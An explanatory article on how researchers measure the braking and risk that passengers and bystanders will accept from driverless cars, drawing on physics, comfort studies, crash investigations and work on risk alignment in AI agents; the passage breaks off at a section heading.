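# Finding out what AI behavior people will accept in routine situations and in emergencies

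## Comfort thresholds, risk thresholds and the people affected

An AI system that acts in the world, such as a driverless car or a software agent that books dinners for its user, imposes some discomfort and risk on people. How much they will accept depends on the situation. A passenger who dislikes hard braking on an ordinary trip may want it when a child runs into the road. Researchers find these limits through elicitation, which is any procedure for learning what people want or will accept by asking or observing them. This work draws on transport psychology, behavioral economics and AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people want.

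Most of the measurements come from driving. For example, a driverless car might approach a pedestrian crossing at 50 km/h with a passenger in the back seat, a pedestrian near the kerb and another driver close behind. The passenger is a user, meaning a person who chooses, rides in or instructs the AI system. The pedestrian and the other driver are bystanders, meaning people the car affects who neither chose it nor instruct it. What all three will accept depends on the context, meaning the features of the situation that change people's answers, above all whether it is routine or an emergency. Driverless cars already carry the public. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

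### Stopping from 50 km/h

A car that slows at a constant rate a from a speed v needs v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers a distance of

d = v²/2a

At 50 km/h, v is 13.9 metres per second. The table gives the stopping distance for four rates of braking and the speed at which the car would reach a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead.

| Deceleration | Distance to stop | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
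|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s² | 64 m | 42 km/h |
| 2.5 m/s² | 39 m | 35 km/h |
| 3.5 m/s² | 28 m | 26 km/h |
| 8 m/s² | 12 m | stops 8 m short |

The last rate is close to the maximum for an ordinary car on a dry road. The figures exclude any delay before the brakes take hold, and at this speed each half-second of delay adds about 7 metres.

*Balancing comfort and efficiency* (Carlowitz, Madigan and Goodridge, 2026) tested the three gentler braking rates on 41 passengers in a real automated car. They generally preferred 1.5 or 2.5 m/s² but accepted 3.5 m/s² when a pedestrian came into view more unexpectedly. If a designer turned the everyday preference into a fixed limit of 2.5 m/s², routine stops would be comfortable, but the car would hit the pedestrian at 35 km/h when harder braking would have stopped it in time.

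Dropping the limit altogether is no better, because a car free to brake at 8 m/s² whenever its software suspects an obstacle would brake hard for shadows and plastic bags. Its passengers would be thrown about, and few would ride in it again. Hard braking can also injure people in the car. Mogg (2026), in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, reported such injuries among test drivers for Waymo and for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

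Driving more slowly partly solves this problem. Rearranging the formula gives v = √(2ad), so a car braking at a gentle 2.5 m/s² can stop within 12 metres from 28 km/h. The lower speed means a longer trip for the passenger and for everyone queueing behind. Approach speed is therefore another behavior with its own limits of acceptability, and for the pedestrian it may matter more than the braking.

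### Users and bystanders in real crashes

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigators, describes a collision near a school in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026. A nine-year-old girl hurried out between stopped vehicles, and a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) struck her. She reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car braked hard to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, a figure from Waymo's own model. If both figures are right, the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with the human driver, because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed.

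The car had just dropped off its passenger and was empty, so there was no passenger comfort to protect. Although the car braked, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, opened an investigation into whether it "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. That question includes the car's speed in the seconds before the girl appeared, when nothing had yet gone wrong.

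Hard braking is a danger to people behind the car. Zoox described two crashes of this kind from April 2024 in the chronology it filed with a recall. In Las Vegas, one of its test vehicles braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside, and a motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, ran into the back of it. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcycle riding between the lanes approached fast, the software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcycle hit the car. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concluded that the company's vehicles had contributed to four collisions, three of which involved injuries. The Las Vegas crash is a problem for any simple rule of caution, because braking to protect the cyclist endangered the motorcyclist.

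### The acceptance function

Let A(x; c, g) be the share of group g that accepts behavior of strength x in context c. In the crossing example, x might be the braking rate, c a routine stop and g the car's passengers. The threshold at level q for group g in context c is the largest x for which A(x; c, g) is at least q.

A comfort threshold is the strongest form of a behavior that a given share of people find comfortable, such as the hardest braking that 80% of a car's passengers find comfortable at a routine stop. A risk threshold is the highest probability of a given harm that a given share of people will accept, such as the highest chance of a rear-end collision that 80% of drivers behind the car will accept.

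An example with invented numbers shows how the definition behaves. Here the group is passengers, asked whether they would accept each rate of braking.

| Deceleration | Routine stop | Pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s² | 95% | 15% |
| 2.5 m/s² | 80% | 45% |
| 3.5 m/s² | 40% | 85% |
| 8 m/s² | 2% | 75% |

When q is 75%, the threshold among these four rates is 2.5 m/s² for the routine stop and 8 m/s² for the emergency. At 80%, the routine threshold is unchanged, but the emergency threshold falls to 3.5 m/s², at which the car hits the pedestrian at 26 km/h. At 90%, no rate in the emergency column qualifies. Acceptance in that column also rises before it falls as braking gets harder, because braking too gently is unacceptable when somebody is in the way. A threshold defined as the largest acceptable x gives only the upper limit of what people will accept, and in an emergency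 the lower limit may be the one that matters.

An experiment can estimate A, but somebody has to choose q, c and g on other grounds. Setting q at 80% means deciding that the car will behave the same way even if one person in five objects. That seems tolerable for a jolt but much less so for a risk of injury.

The choice of g determines whose objections count. A study of passengers, for example, contains no answers from motorcyclists. Pooling everyone into one group does not solve this, because many mildly inconvenienced passengers can then outvote a few pedestrians with far more at stake.

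The line between routine situations and emergencies is just as contestable. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* describes a crash in Phoenix in which a Waymo braked suddenly for a cat, hit it anyway, and several cars ran into the Waymo and into each other. No person was hurt, and the cat ran off. Whether a cat in the road is an emergency that justifies hard braking in traffic depends on how one weighs the cat's life against the risk to the people behind, which acceleration data can't settle.

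Zoox and its regulator, NHTSA, discussed the same crashes but disagreed about how much risk is reasonable. Over months of meetings, Zoox explained its preliminary view that neither braking problem was a defect or an unreasonable risk, because the situations were rare and the consequences mild. It filed the recall in March 2025 "in light of NHTSA's position", after updating the software.

### Discomfort, perceived risk and acceptability

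The word "accepts" also needs care because researchers often treat three reactions as one, although each can change without the others. Felt discomfort is an unpleasant state of body or mind, such as the feeling of being jolted against a seat belt. Perceived risk is a person's sense of how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. Acceptability is a person's judgment of whether the car should have behaved as it did in the circumstances.

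Peng, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualising user comfort in automated driving*, found that studies often use comfort, perceived safety and trust interchangeably. One study they cite described perceived safety as "feeling relaxed, safe and comfortable". In their workshop, nine experts associated comfort with calm and pleasantness, and discomfort with more intense states such as anxiety. This suggests that comfort and discomfort are not simple opposites, so a ride can be free of distress without being comfortable.

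Rating scales can conflate comfort with acceptability. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025) gave participants a knob that ran from 0 (extremely uncomfortable) to 10 (extremely comfortable). They based the scale on SAE J1060, an industry standard for rating ride comfort, which treats scores up to 4 as unacceptable, 5 as borderline and 6 or more as acceptable. A passenger using such a scale cannot report that a stop was extremely uncomfortable but entirely the right thing to do.

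Stange, Helweg and Vollrath (2022), in *Take a Seat!*, came closer to separating the reactions. Thirty people sat in a stationary driving simulator while an automated car approached a junction where a pedestrian or cyclist was crossing. They pressed a button to start the braking, in some trials at the moment they thought ideal and in others at the last moment they found acceptable. At 50 km/h, the average distance from the crossing person was 63.1 metres for the ideal moment and 41.4 metres for the last acceptable one. These distances correspond to decelerations of about 1.5 and 2.3 m/s² by the stopping formula, or slightly more, since the car stopped at a line short of the person.

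After each trial, participants rated how pleasant the driving had been and, separately, how risky it had seemed, on an eight-step scale from harmless through unpleasant and dangerous to not acceptable. At 50 km/h, the average risk rating was 1.6 for the ideal moment and 3.3, between "medium" and "very" unpleasant, for the last acceptable one. People were willing to accept braking that they also rated as clearly unpleasant. The study separates comfort from risk imperfectly, because the top step of the risk scale is a judgment of acceptability and participants in a stationary simulator could not feel the car slow down. Stange and colleagues add that choosing the moment themselves may have made participants feel less at risk than real passengers would.

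The experiment by van Elburg and colleagues did include motion. Their simulator moved 32 participants according to recordings from a real car, driven in a calm or a more dynamic style. In each run the car stopped at a stop sign, with or without a pedestrian crossing. The accelerations were the same with and without the pedestrian, and only the waiting time at the sign differed. The pedestrian doubled the drop in comfort in the dynamic style but made no significant difference in the calm one. One participant found a repeated run more aggressive and was surprised to learn that it was the same run. The discomfort people report evidently comes partly from fear for the person in front of the car, as well as from the forces on their own bodies.

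A pedestrian in the road made the same braking feel worse in the simulator, but in the track test by Carlowitz and colleagues, passengers were more willing to accept hard braking when a pedestrian appeared unexpectedly. The two experiments involved different people, so the comparison is only suggestive. If both effects hold, though, a designer who minimizes reported discomfort will soften the car's braking exactly when its passengers want it to brake hard.

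### Wishes that nobody has recorded

Evidence about what people will accept consists of stated preferences, which are inferred from what people say they want or would choose, and revealed preferences, which are inferred from choices with real consequences. The button presses in the stationary simulator had no real consequences, so they count as stated preferences even though they look like behavior.

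Both kinds of evidence matter more because designers cannot work out the right behavior from the odds alone. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) explain why in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*. A coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1 has the same average payoff, 4.5, as one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001, but hardly anyone finds the two equally attractive. People also differ in their attitudes to risk. In one of the paper's examples, Nate and Kate both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one, and both put the chance of getting a table there at about half. Nate takes the gamble, while Kate books the mediocre place. To choose for them, a software agent needs information about how each of them regards risk, as well as their tastes and the odds.

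Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to set an AI agent's attitude to risk. The agent can be a proxy that copies its user's attitude, or an off-the-shelf tool whose attitude the developer sets or tightly constrains. For a dinner, the proxy seems right because Kate bears the consequences of her own caution. At the crossing, a proxy would let a passenger in a hurry decide how much risk the pedestrian faces. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore treat alignment as a relation among the AI system, its users, its developers and society at large, with bystanders included only as part of society at large.

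Before the people at the crossing have met, the car's designer has to specify an approach speed, a limit on how hard the car brakes and a rule for when it may exceed that limit. The passenger may have rated an earlier ride, but the pedestrian and the driver behind have usually left no record of what they want, and they may want opposite kinds of braking.

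## Measuring which vehicle motions passengers find comfortable

Designers need a braking limit in metres per second squared, but passengers can only describe how a stop felt. Researchers turn those judgments into a limit in five steps. They choose a set of motions, ask people to rate each one, put everyone's ratings on a common scale, fit a model that links the ratings to the motions, and use it to find the strongest motion that still gets an acceptable rating. In *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023) at Delft University of Technology followed all five steps and arrived at a limit of 1.23 m/s² for a forward push. That is well below the braking rates that passengers accepted in the track test by Carlowitz and colleagues. Much of the gap probably comes from choices researchers make in these steps.

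### From a push to a threshold

Twenty-three university staff and students, with an average age of 29, sat one at a time in the front half of a Toyota Yaris on a moving platform. With their eyes closed, they felt short pushes forward, backward, left and right. Peak acceleration ranged from 0.4 to 2 m/s², and peak jerk from 1 to 15 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so a push with high jerk comes on suddenly. The team chose accelerations found in ordinary traffic. In their own recordings of city driving in The Hague, 99% of accelerations were below 2.2 m/s².

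Some of the pushes followed a sine wave, in which the seat speeds up and then slows down by the same amount. If the peak acceleration is a and the push lasts T seconds, the acceleration at time t is

a sin(2πt/T)

and its peak jerk is

J = 2πa/T

At a given peak acceleration, a push with higher jerk is therefore shorter. One that peaks at 1.1 m/s² lasts 1.7 seconds if its peak jerk is 4 m/s³, but half a second if it is 15 m/s³. The remaining pushes had a triangular profile, in which acceleration changes at a constant rate between its peaks. The platform could move only about half a metre from its centre, which ruled out long, strong pushes. That left 15 sine and 19 triangular pushes, each in four directions, or 136 in total.

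The team collected ratings using magnitude estimation, in which people rate the strength of a sensation with a number relative to a reference. Participants first felt an average push three times and learned to call its discomfort 100. They would then give 200 to a push that felt twice as uncomfortable and 50 to one that felt half as uncomfortable. This method allows finer distinctions than a short rating scale, but people use numbers differently, so one person may give 200 to a push that another rates 130.

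The team dealt with this at the end of the session. Each participant wrote down the number that he or she would give to each of seven labels: Excellent, Very good, Good, So-so, Bad, Very bad and Terrible. The researchers numbered the labels from n = 1 to n = 7 and fitted a curve for each person:

rating = k × nᵇ

Here k and b describe how that person uses numbers. Solving for n converts any of the person's ratings to a position on the scale of labels. Suppose, with invented figures, that two participants both rate a push at 100. For a participant with k = 40 and b = 1, n is 2.5, halfway between Very good and Good. For a participant with k = 20 and b = 1.33, the median value of b in the study, n is 3.4, between Good and So-so.

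The team then modelled the probability that a participant would place a push at label j or better:

log [P(label ≤ j) / P(label > j)] = βⱼ + βₐa + β_J J + …

The remaining terms cover direction, profile and the interaction of acceleration with jerk. To find the highest acceleration for each label, the team set the left-hand side to 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 62%, and solved for a, using the median of the participants' individual coefficients. The table gives the results in m/s² for sine pushes with a peak jerk of 8 m/s³.

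| Label | Forward | Backward | Sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Very good | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Good | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| So-so | 1.23 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| Bad | 1.89 | 1.79 | 1.64 |
| Very bad | 2.12 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

Anything stronger counts as Terrible. For forward pushes, this last threshold is extrapolated, because the strongest push in the experiment peaked at 2 m/s².

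De Winkel and colleagues suggest So-so as the limit of acceptable acceleration, which gives 1.23 m/s². A designer could use the same data to set the limit at Good (0.89 m/s²) or Bad (1.89 m/s²). The table also describes a typical participant, whereas a comfort threshold, as defined earlier, depends on the share of people who find a motion comfortable. To find the limit for 80% of passengers, one would have to calculate each person's limit and see how much the limits vary, preferably with more than 23 people.

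### Acceleration, direction and jerk

Stronger acceleration increased discomfort for 22 of the 23 participants. In a simpler model fitted to everyone's ratings together, each additional 1 m/s² increased discomfort by about 2.3 labels for a forward push, 2.5 for a backward push and 3.0 for a sideways push. The team had expected forward motion to feel best because the seat gives the body more support in that direction.

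On average, participants found pushes with higher jerk slightly more comfortable, although engineers usually try to keep jerk low. An increase of 10 m/s³ improved the rating by about half a label. Higher jerk went with less discomfort for 12 participants and more discomfort for six. Some participants said afterwards that the sharpest pushes ended too quickly to matter, while others disliked the stronger kick.

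The experiment can't separate the effect of jerk from the effect of duration. By the formula for peak jerk, raising the jerk at a fixed peak acceleration always shortens the push, so participants may have liked the short duration and been indifferent to the jerk. The results for triangular pushes fit this explanation, because twenty participants found them more comfortable than sine pushes, and a triangular push is 36% shorter than a sine push with the same peak acceleration and jerk. The team did not test the very abrupt onset that can occur in hard braking, and they do not rule out that high jerk makes discomfort worse.

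*User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving* (Horn, Rossner and colleagues, 2024) reports that passengers in an earlier simulator experiment by Bellem and colleagues disliked braking that began with rapid jerk lasting two seconds. Jerk that lasts longer builds up more acceleration, so a limit on jerk alone doesn't distinguish a brief twitch from the start of a hard stop. A very low limit also makes braking build up slowly. At 1 m/s³, a car needs two and a half seconds to reach a deceleration of 2.5 m/s².

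### Why published limits disagree

The Delft limit for forward motion is close to an earlier estimate. Hoberock (1976), in *A Survey of Longitudinal Acceleration Comfort Studies in Ground Transportation Vehicles*, judged that steady accelerations of 1.08 to 1.47 m/s² were probably acceptable in public transport and that jerk above 2.94 m/s³ was probably unacceptable. He warned that the studies he reviewed differed too much to support firm conclusions about any particular combination of acceleration and jerk.

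The limits are lower for trains. In research on Swedish railways reviewed by de Winkel and colleagues, Förstberg (2000) found that 20% of passengers reported discomfort at a sideways acceleration of 0.84 m/s² and 50% at 1.18 m/s². For jerk, the same percentages reported discomfort at 0.42 and 0.6 m/s³. International standards for cars are much more permissive. ISO 22179, which covers adaptive cruise control, allows braking of 3.5 to 5 m/s² and negative jerk of 2.5 to 5 m/s³, depending on speed.

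| Source | Motion | Acceleration limit (m/s²) | Jerk limit (m/s³) | Meaning of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoberock | Forward and backward, public transport | 1.08–1.47 | 2.94 | Probably acceptable, from a review |
| Förstberg | Sideways, trains | 0.84 / 1.18 | 0.42 / 0.6 | 20% / 50% report discomfort |
| ISO 22179 | Braking, adaptive cruise control | 3.5–5 | 2.5–5 | Maximum that the system may apply |
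| de Winkel and colleagues | Forward, simulator | 1.23 | None | Typical person's So-so |

Some of these differences are easy to explain. People tolerate less sideways motion than forward motion, and other Swedish research found that train passengers tolerated the least motion when walking, more when standing and the most when seated. The limits also differ because Förstberg's are based on the share of people who complain, while the cruise-control standard caps what a machine may do. De Winkel and colleagues note that the standard gives no empirical basis for its values.

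The jerk figures differ because studies smooth their data by different amounts. Researchers usually calculate jerk from recorded acceleration, which magnifies every small vibration in the recording, so they smooth the signal first. When Förstberg used a different pair of filters, the limits came out at 0.52 m/s² for acceleration and 1.18 m/s³ for jerk. A widely cited study of everyday driving averaged acceleration over one second before calculating jerk. That averaging would make one of the half-second pushes from Delft appear to have about a seventh of its true peak acceleration. A jerk limit therefore means little unless the filter is also reported, and a designer who copies 0.42 m/s³ into a car with different sensors and filters is setting a different limit.

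ISO 2631, the standard for human exposure to vibration and shock, predicts discomfort with a formula that weights vibration by frequency. When the Delft team applied this formula to their own data, it explained only about a quarter of the variation in a typical participant's ratings, because it predicts more discomfort at higher frequencies and the participants reported less. The part of the standard that deals with shocks explained about 60%, mostly because its predictions follow peak acceleration closely. The team's own model explained 75%, but it had the advantage of having more variables and being fitted to the same pushes. It also can't predict how a push with a new shape would feel.

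According to ISO 2631, no formula for predicting comfort from vibration can be complete, because a vibration that is unacceptable in one situation may be "pleasant or exhilarating in another."

A common test procedure would remove some of the disagreement. *Experimental Setup for the Comfort Evaluation in Automated Vehicle* (Guo, Kedia and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for the US standards agency NIST. An instrumented car brakes repeatedly from a range of speeds and within a range of distances, while researchers record acceleration, jerk and braking time. Varying the distance is useful because it changes how hard the car must brake. Even with a standard procedure, researchers would still have to decide which rating counts as acceptable.

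### Passengers who can see the road

The participants in Delft had nothing to look at and could not tell when the next push would come, and they said this unpredictability was itself uncomfortable. A passenger who sees a stop sign ahead knows why the vehicle will stop and can brace for it.

Horn and colleagues tested this more natural situation with 36 people aged 19 to 63 in an automated Volkswagen Golf on a closed track in Germany. The car slowed for two curves and a speed-limit sign and stopped at a stop sign, using one of three braking profiles:

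- One-Step, a single smooth phase of braking that peaked at 1.0 m/s².
- Two-Step V1, which held 0.5 m/s² for two seconds and then rose gently to 1.0 m/s².
- Two-Step V2, which began in the same way but rose faster, to 1.5 m/s².

The two-step profiles imitated a professional chauffeur, who would lift off the accelerator and let the car coast for about two seconds before braking. Participants rated each manoeuvre from 1 (uncomfortable) to 7 (comfortable) as soon as it ended. They rode with each profile twice, once watching the road and once playing a visual search game on a phone.

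Every profile averaged more than 6 out of 7 in every situation. Neither the differences between profiles nor the effect of the game was statistically significant, though both came close. However, participants ranked V1 first significantly more often than V2, and in interviews some described V2 as sporty, jerky or risky. Half of the participants said they barely noticed the car's movements while playing.

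Nearly all the ratings were near the top of the scale, so they can't be used to find an upper limit on acceptable braking. The experiment sampled only the part of the acceptance function where almost everyone accepts the braking. Finding a threshold requires testing some motions that a fair number of people dislike, which is uncomfortable for the participants and harder to do safely in a real car.

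A backward push of 1.5 m/s² is Bad in the Delft table, but people on the track were happy with braking that peaked at the same value. Several differences might explain this. People on the track could see where they were going, and a dashboard display announced the car's manoeuvres. The braking also built up slowly and was one of a set of gentle stops, whereas the Delft participants compared each push with many harsher ones. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered most. Duration alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the stop from 40 km/h took at least seven seconds even at the highest peak rate, and the Delft participants disliked longer pushes.

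Gentler braking is not always more comfortable, even on a routine trip. In a track study that Horn and colleagues review, Scherer and colleagues (2016) compared two braking profiles. One was modelled on human drivers and peaked at 0.81 m/s², while the other was simpler and peaked at 1.35 m/s². Participants found the gentler profile less pleasant and felt that it began too early. In Horn's own experiment, some people wanted a brisker stop at the stop sign so they could get moving again, as there was no other traffic.

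### Driving styles and the differences between people

Real trips combine braking with steering, speed and distance from the roadside. In *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, Peng, Wei and colleagues studied these together in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds. Twenty-four people rode along a replica of a winding British road in three driving styles. The defensive and aggressive styles were recordings of two real drivers. The third came from a machine-learning controller that kept close to the middle of the lane and looked only one second ahead, which could make the ride feel jerky and robotic.

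In *Understanding and Improving User Comfort in Automated Driving* (Peng, 2024), participants rated their comfort from −5 to +5 on each of 24 stretches of road. They found the defensive driving style the most comfortable and the robotic one the least. Even people who scored high on sensation seeking, a personality trait associated with faster driving, preferred the defensive style.

Peng and colleagues related each rating to the peak speed, acceleration, jerk and rotation on that stretch. Sideways acceleration had the largest effect, with an increase of one standard deviation lowering comfort by 0.93 points on the eleven-point scale. Forward acceleration and braking had no significant effect, but the road had many curves and nothing that required sudden braking, so we can infer little about hard stops. Higher forward-and-backward jerk was again associated with slightly more comfort. This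 gives the Delft finding some support, although nobody has yet varied jerk and duration independently to see which one passengers respond to.

All the measured features of the vehicle's motion together explained only 11% of the variation in comfort. Accounting for who was rating and the driving style raised this to 47%. Limiting acceleration can therefore prevent some uncomfortable rides, but passengers will still differ widely about the rest. People were also more comfortable when the car's speed was similar to their own when they drove the same road.

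Interviews can reveal influences that an experimenter didn't think to vary. In *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?* (Peng, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026), 27 people aged 61 to 88 took a 20-minute ride through and around Delft in a van that appeared to drive itself. A hidden driver controlled the van from behind a partition, while the passengers watched the road on screens. This method, known as Wizard of Oz, let the researchers use busy public roads at up to 100 km/h.

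The passengers wanted early, smooth braking and slower turns, much as the experiments would suggest. But when they discussed how the van dealt with traffic, they most often linked their comfort to its distance from other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The supposed safety driver also reassured many of them. Nine said they felt comfortable overall despite some physical discomfort, such as a jolt over a speed bump. One woman said she would want a relaxed ride on vacation but a faster one when late for an appointment, so even among routine trips, the purpose of the trip can change what a passenger wants.

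These interviews don't establish a comfort threshold, because the hidden drivers were told to drive gently and nobody experienced hard braking. The group was also unusual, since 25 of the 27 had higher education and all had volunteered to ride in an automated vehicle. Still, their answers show that a comfort limit stated only in m/s² leaves out the space the car keeps around itself, which matters to passengers, cyclists and pedestrians.

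### Instruments for recording discomfort

A rating given after a ride is easy to collect, but it reduces several minutes to one number and can hide a temporary drop in comfort. In a 2025 simulator study by van Elburg and colleagues, participants used a knob to rate their comfort throughout each drive. Comfort fell in the bend before the stop sign and during braking, then recovered once the car had stopped. With the calm driving style and a pedestrian crossing, it generally ended higher than before, and some participants said that the timely stop had increased their trust.

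Continuous ratings are harder to give, however. Each participant experienced every condition twice so that the researchers could check for consistency. In each condition, they had to discard the knob data from 7 to 11 of the 32 participants, because some had misunderstood the knob or hardly used it and others had given conflicting ratings to identical runs. They also excluded someone whose scores seemed unrealistic and who said afterwards that it was normal for a car to nudge a pedestrian. Excluding such a person makes sense when estimating an average dip in comfort, but when setting a threshold based on what share of people accept something, it means deciding whose opinion counts.

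*Development and Evaluation of Comfort Assessment Approaches for Passengers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Su, Brooks and Jia, 2023) compared a pressure button with an ordinary seven-point scale. Participants pressed the button harder the more discomfort they felt, an idea taken from the way passengers grip the door handle when frightened. Ten people watched 27 short simulated drives from a stationary seat, each drive twice, and rated them with both instruments. As in Delft, the researchers first had to fit a curve for each person, this time to convert the force of a press into a point on the scale.

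The team measured repeatability by dividing the lower of a person's two ratings of the same drive by the higher, so identical ratings scored 1. The scale averaged 0.82 and the button 0.74. Merging the seven levels into three raised the averages to 0.92 and 0.87, but coarser scales make it easier to give the same answer twice, so the higher scores don't necessarily mean better measurement. The comparison was also unfair because it didn't test the button's main advantage, which is that passengers can use it during a ride. Participants used both instruments only after each video had ended.

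Bodily signals could make it possible to measure discomfort without asking passengers. Van Elburg and colleagues used electrodes on two fingers to record skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats under stress. A computer model using only this signal correctly classified about 74% of new cases as calm or dynamic driving. The researchers consider skin conductance a promising objective measure, but adding it to data on the car's motion didn't improve predictions of the comfort knob's position. The average error on the ten-point scale was 1.33 points with motion alone, 1.66 with skin conductance alone and 1.35 with both. Skin conductance also rises with motion sickness, mental effort and excitement, which a designer would want to distinguish from fear.

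The study was mainly meant to test whether a camera could recognize fear in passengers' faces. The crossing pedestrian made passengers more uncomfortable in the dynamic driving style, but not in the calm one. The team attributes this added discomfort to what would have happened if the car had failed to stop.

The researchers looked for fear during the dynamic drive with the pedestrian, where discomfort was greatest. A neural network classified each frame of webcam video as neutral or as one of six emotions. Of the 24 participants with usable recordings, 15 kept a neutral face throughout, even though their knob and skin conductance readings indicated discomfort. Of the nine who reacted, eight looked happy and four looked surprised at some point. Fear was never the dominant emotion and made up about 0.2% of the network's combined scores.

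The experimental setup may explain some of this. The network was known to mistake fear for sadness or surprise, some participants wore eye-tracking glasses that covered part of the face, and everyone knew the danger was simulated. But when the researchers compared the videos with the ratings, they found no visible reactions that the network had missed. Two earlier studies of automated driving, one in a simulator and one with driving videos, had also detected no fear. The smiles typically came after the pedestrian had crossed, possibly out of relief. A car that used passengers' facial expressions to assess its braking would have recorded the most uncomfortable stop in the experiment as neutral or even enjoyable.

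## How acceptance changes between routine and emergency situations

Most of the comfort ratings described so far come from rides on which nothing went wrong, so passengers had little reason to want hard braking. In their track test, Carlowitz and colleagues varied how long an approaching pedestrian was visible at a crossing. The passengers, all accustomed to European driving norms, generally preferred gentler braking but accepted the hardest rate, 3.5 m/s², when the pedestrian came into view more unexpectedly.

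They also tested the same braking rates at a blind intersection, where another vehicle approached on some runs. Passengers again preferred 1.5 or 2.5 m/s², and the approaching vehicle affected their comfort ratings less than the braking rate did.

### Braking that the situation requires

Passengers may have been comparing the braking they felt with the braking the situation required. Suppose a pedestrian comes into view when a car travelling at speed v is t seconds away. The car has a distance of vt in which to stop, so by the stopping formula it must brake at

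a = v/2t

The table shows the results for a car travelling at 50 km/h.

| Time between first sight and arrival | Braking needed to stop in time |
|---|---|
| 4.6 s | 1.5 m/s² |
| 2.8 s | 2.5 m/s² |
| 2.0 s | 3.5 m/s² |
| 1.4 s | 5 m/s² |
| 0.9 s | about 8 m/s² |

If the brakes took half a second to take hold, a pedestrian who appeared two seconds ahead would require 4.6 m/s² instead of 3.5.

If the pedestrian has been in plain view for five seconds, a stop at 3.5 m/s² suggests that the software reacted late. If the pedestrian appeared two seconds ago, the same stop is the gentlest one that avoids a collision. Passengers who can see the road can tell the difference, which would explain why they disliked the stop in the first case but accepted it in the second.

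There are at least two possible explanations for the weaker effect of the approaching vehicle. A blind intersection calls for caution whether or not anyone is coming, so the other vehicle may have given passengers little extra reason to want harder braking. Passengers may also have worried less about a driver protected by a car than about a person on foot. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because it varied when the pedestrian appeared but only whether the vehicle was present. Passengers might also have been more willing to accept hard braking for a vehicle that came into view late.

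The hardest stop on the track was much gentler than emergency braking. *Autonomes Fahren*, a 2015 book on automated driving, estimates that on a flat, dry street with good tires, an average driver might brake at 5 m/s² and a hypothetical automated car at 7 m/s², which is twice the highest rate in the test. The result therefore shows that passengers accept harder braking when a pedestrian appears late, but not how much harder. Their limit in an emergency could be 4 m/s² or as high as the tires allow.

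### Two thresholds for the same passenger

In the simulator study by Stange and colleagues, the passengers who chose when the car should brake each picked two moments in the same scene. The ideal moment was when braking seemed completely safe, and the last acceptable moment was the latest at which it still seemed safe enough for the car to stop at the line. The team ran the test at two speeds.

| | 30 km/h | 50 km/h |
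|---|---|---|
| Distance from the person, ideal moment | 39.3 m | 63.1 m |
| Distance from the person, last acceptable moment | 27.3 m | 41.4 m |
| Time to collision, ideal moment | 4.7 s | 4.5 s |
| Time to collision, last acceptable moment | 3.3 s | 3.0 s |
| Braking needed, ideal moment | 0.9 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| Braking needed, last acceptable moment | 1.3 m/s² | 2.3 m/s² |

The first four rows are averages from the experiment. The last two are slight underestimates from the stopping formula.

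The two thresholds are 12 metres apart at 30 km/h and almost 22 metres apart at 50 km/h, which is about 1.5 seconds at either speed. Waiting until the last acceptable moment means braking about 50% harder. Passengers evidently tolerate a fair amount of variation in an ordinary encounter before they object.

The table also suggests that these passengers did not have a fixed limit on braking. At 50 km/h, they were willing to wait until the car needed to brake at 2.3 m/s². With the same limit at 30 km/h, they would have waited until the person was about 15 metres away, but they pressed the button at 27 metres. The time to collision stayed nearly constant, differing between the speeds by only a few tenths of a second, although that difference was statistically significant. A limit in seconds would therefore describe their choices better than one in m/s².

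Part of the reason may be that the simulator didn't move. People who can't feel a car slowing down have to judge by how fast the gap closes, whereas in a moving car they might give more weight to the braking itself. However, Stange and colleagues report average times similar to those from earlier studies, including one with a real vehicle at a test site.

The experiment mainly tested the effect of seating. Passengers sat in the driver's seat for some trials and the passenger seat for others, because the team thought people might feel less in control away from the driver's seat. The seat made no significant difference to when they braked or how risky the encounter seemed, so a designer can probably leave it out of the context. Passengers did brake at significantly different distances depending on whether the person crossing was on foot or on a bicycle, and which way that person was going.

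*How do drivers negotiate intersections with pedestrians?* reports a simulator experiment in which human drivers' responses depended mainly on how soon the pedestrian would arrive and how visible the pedestrian was. The pedestrian's size, the width of the lane and the presence of a zebra crossing had no significant influence. Because the participants were driving, the results don't show what a passenger would accept, but Carlowitz and colleagues also varied time and visibility at their crossing.

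Both moments in Stange's study concerned how late the car could begin an ordinary stop, not an emergency one. On average, passengers rated even the last acceptable moment as unpleasant rather than dangerous. The later threshold therefore marks the limit of what they would accept when the car could have braked earlier. If a pedestrian steps out one second ahead of the car, it is already too late to brake within that limit.

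### When people excuse a broken rule

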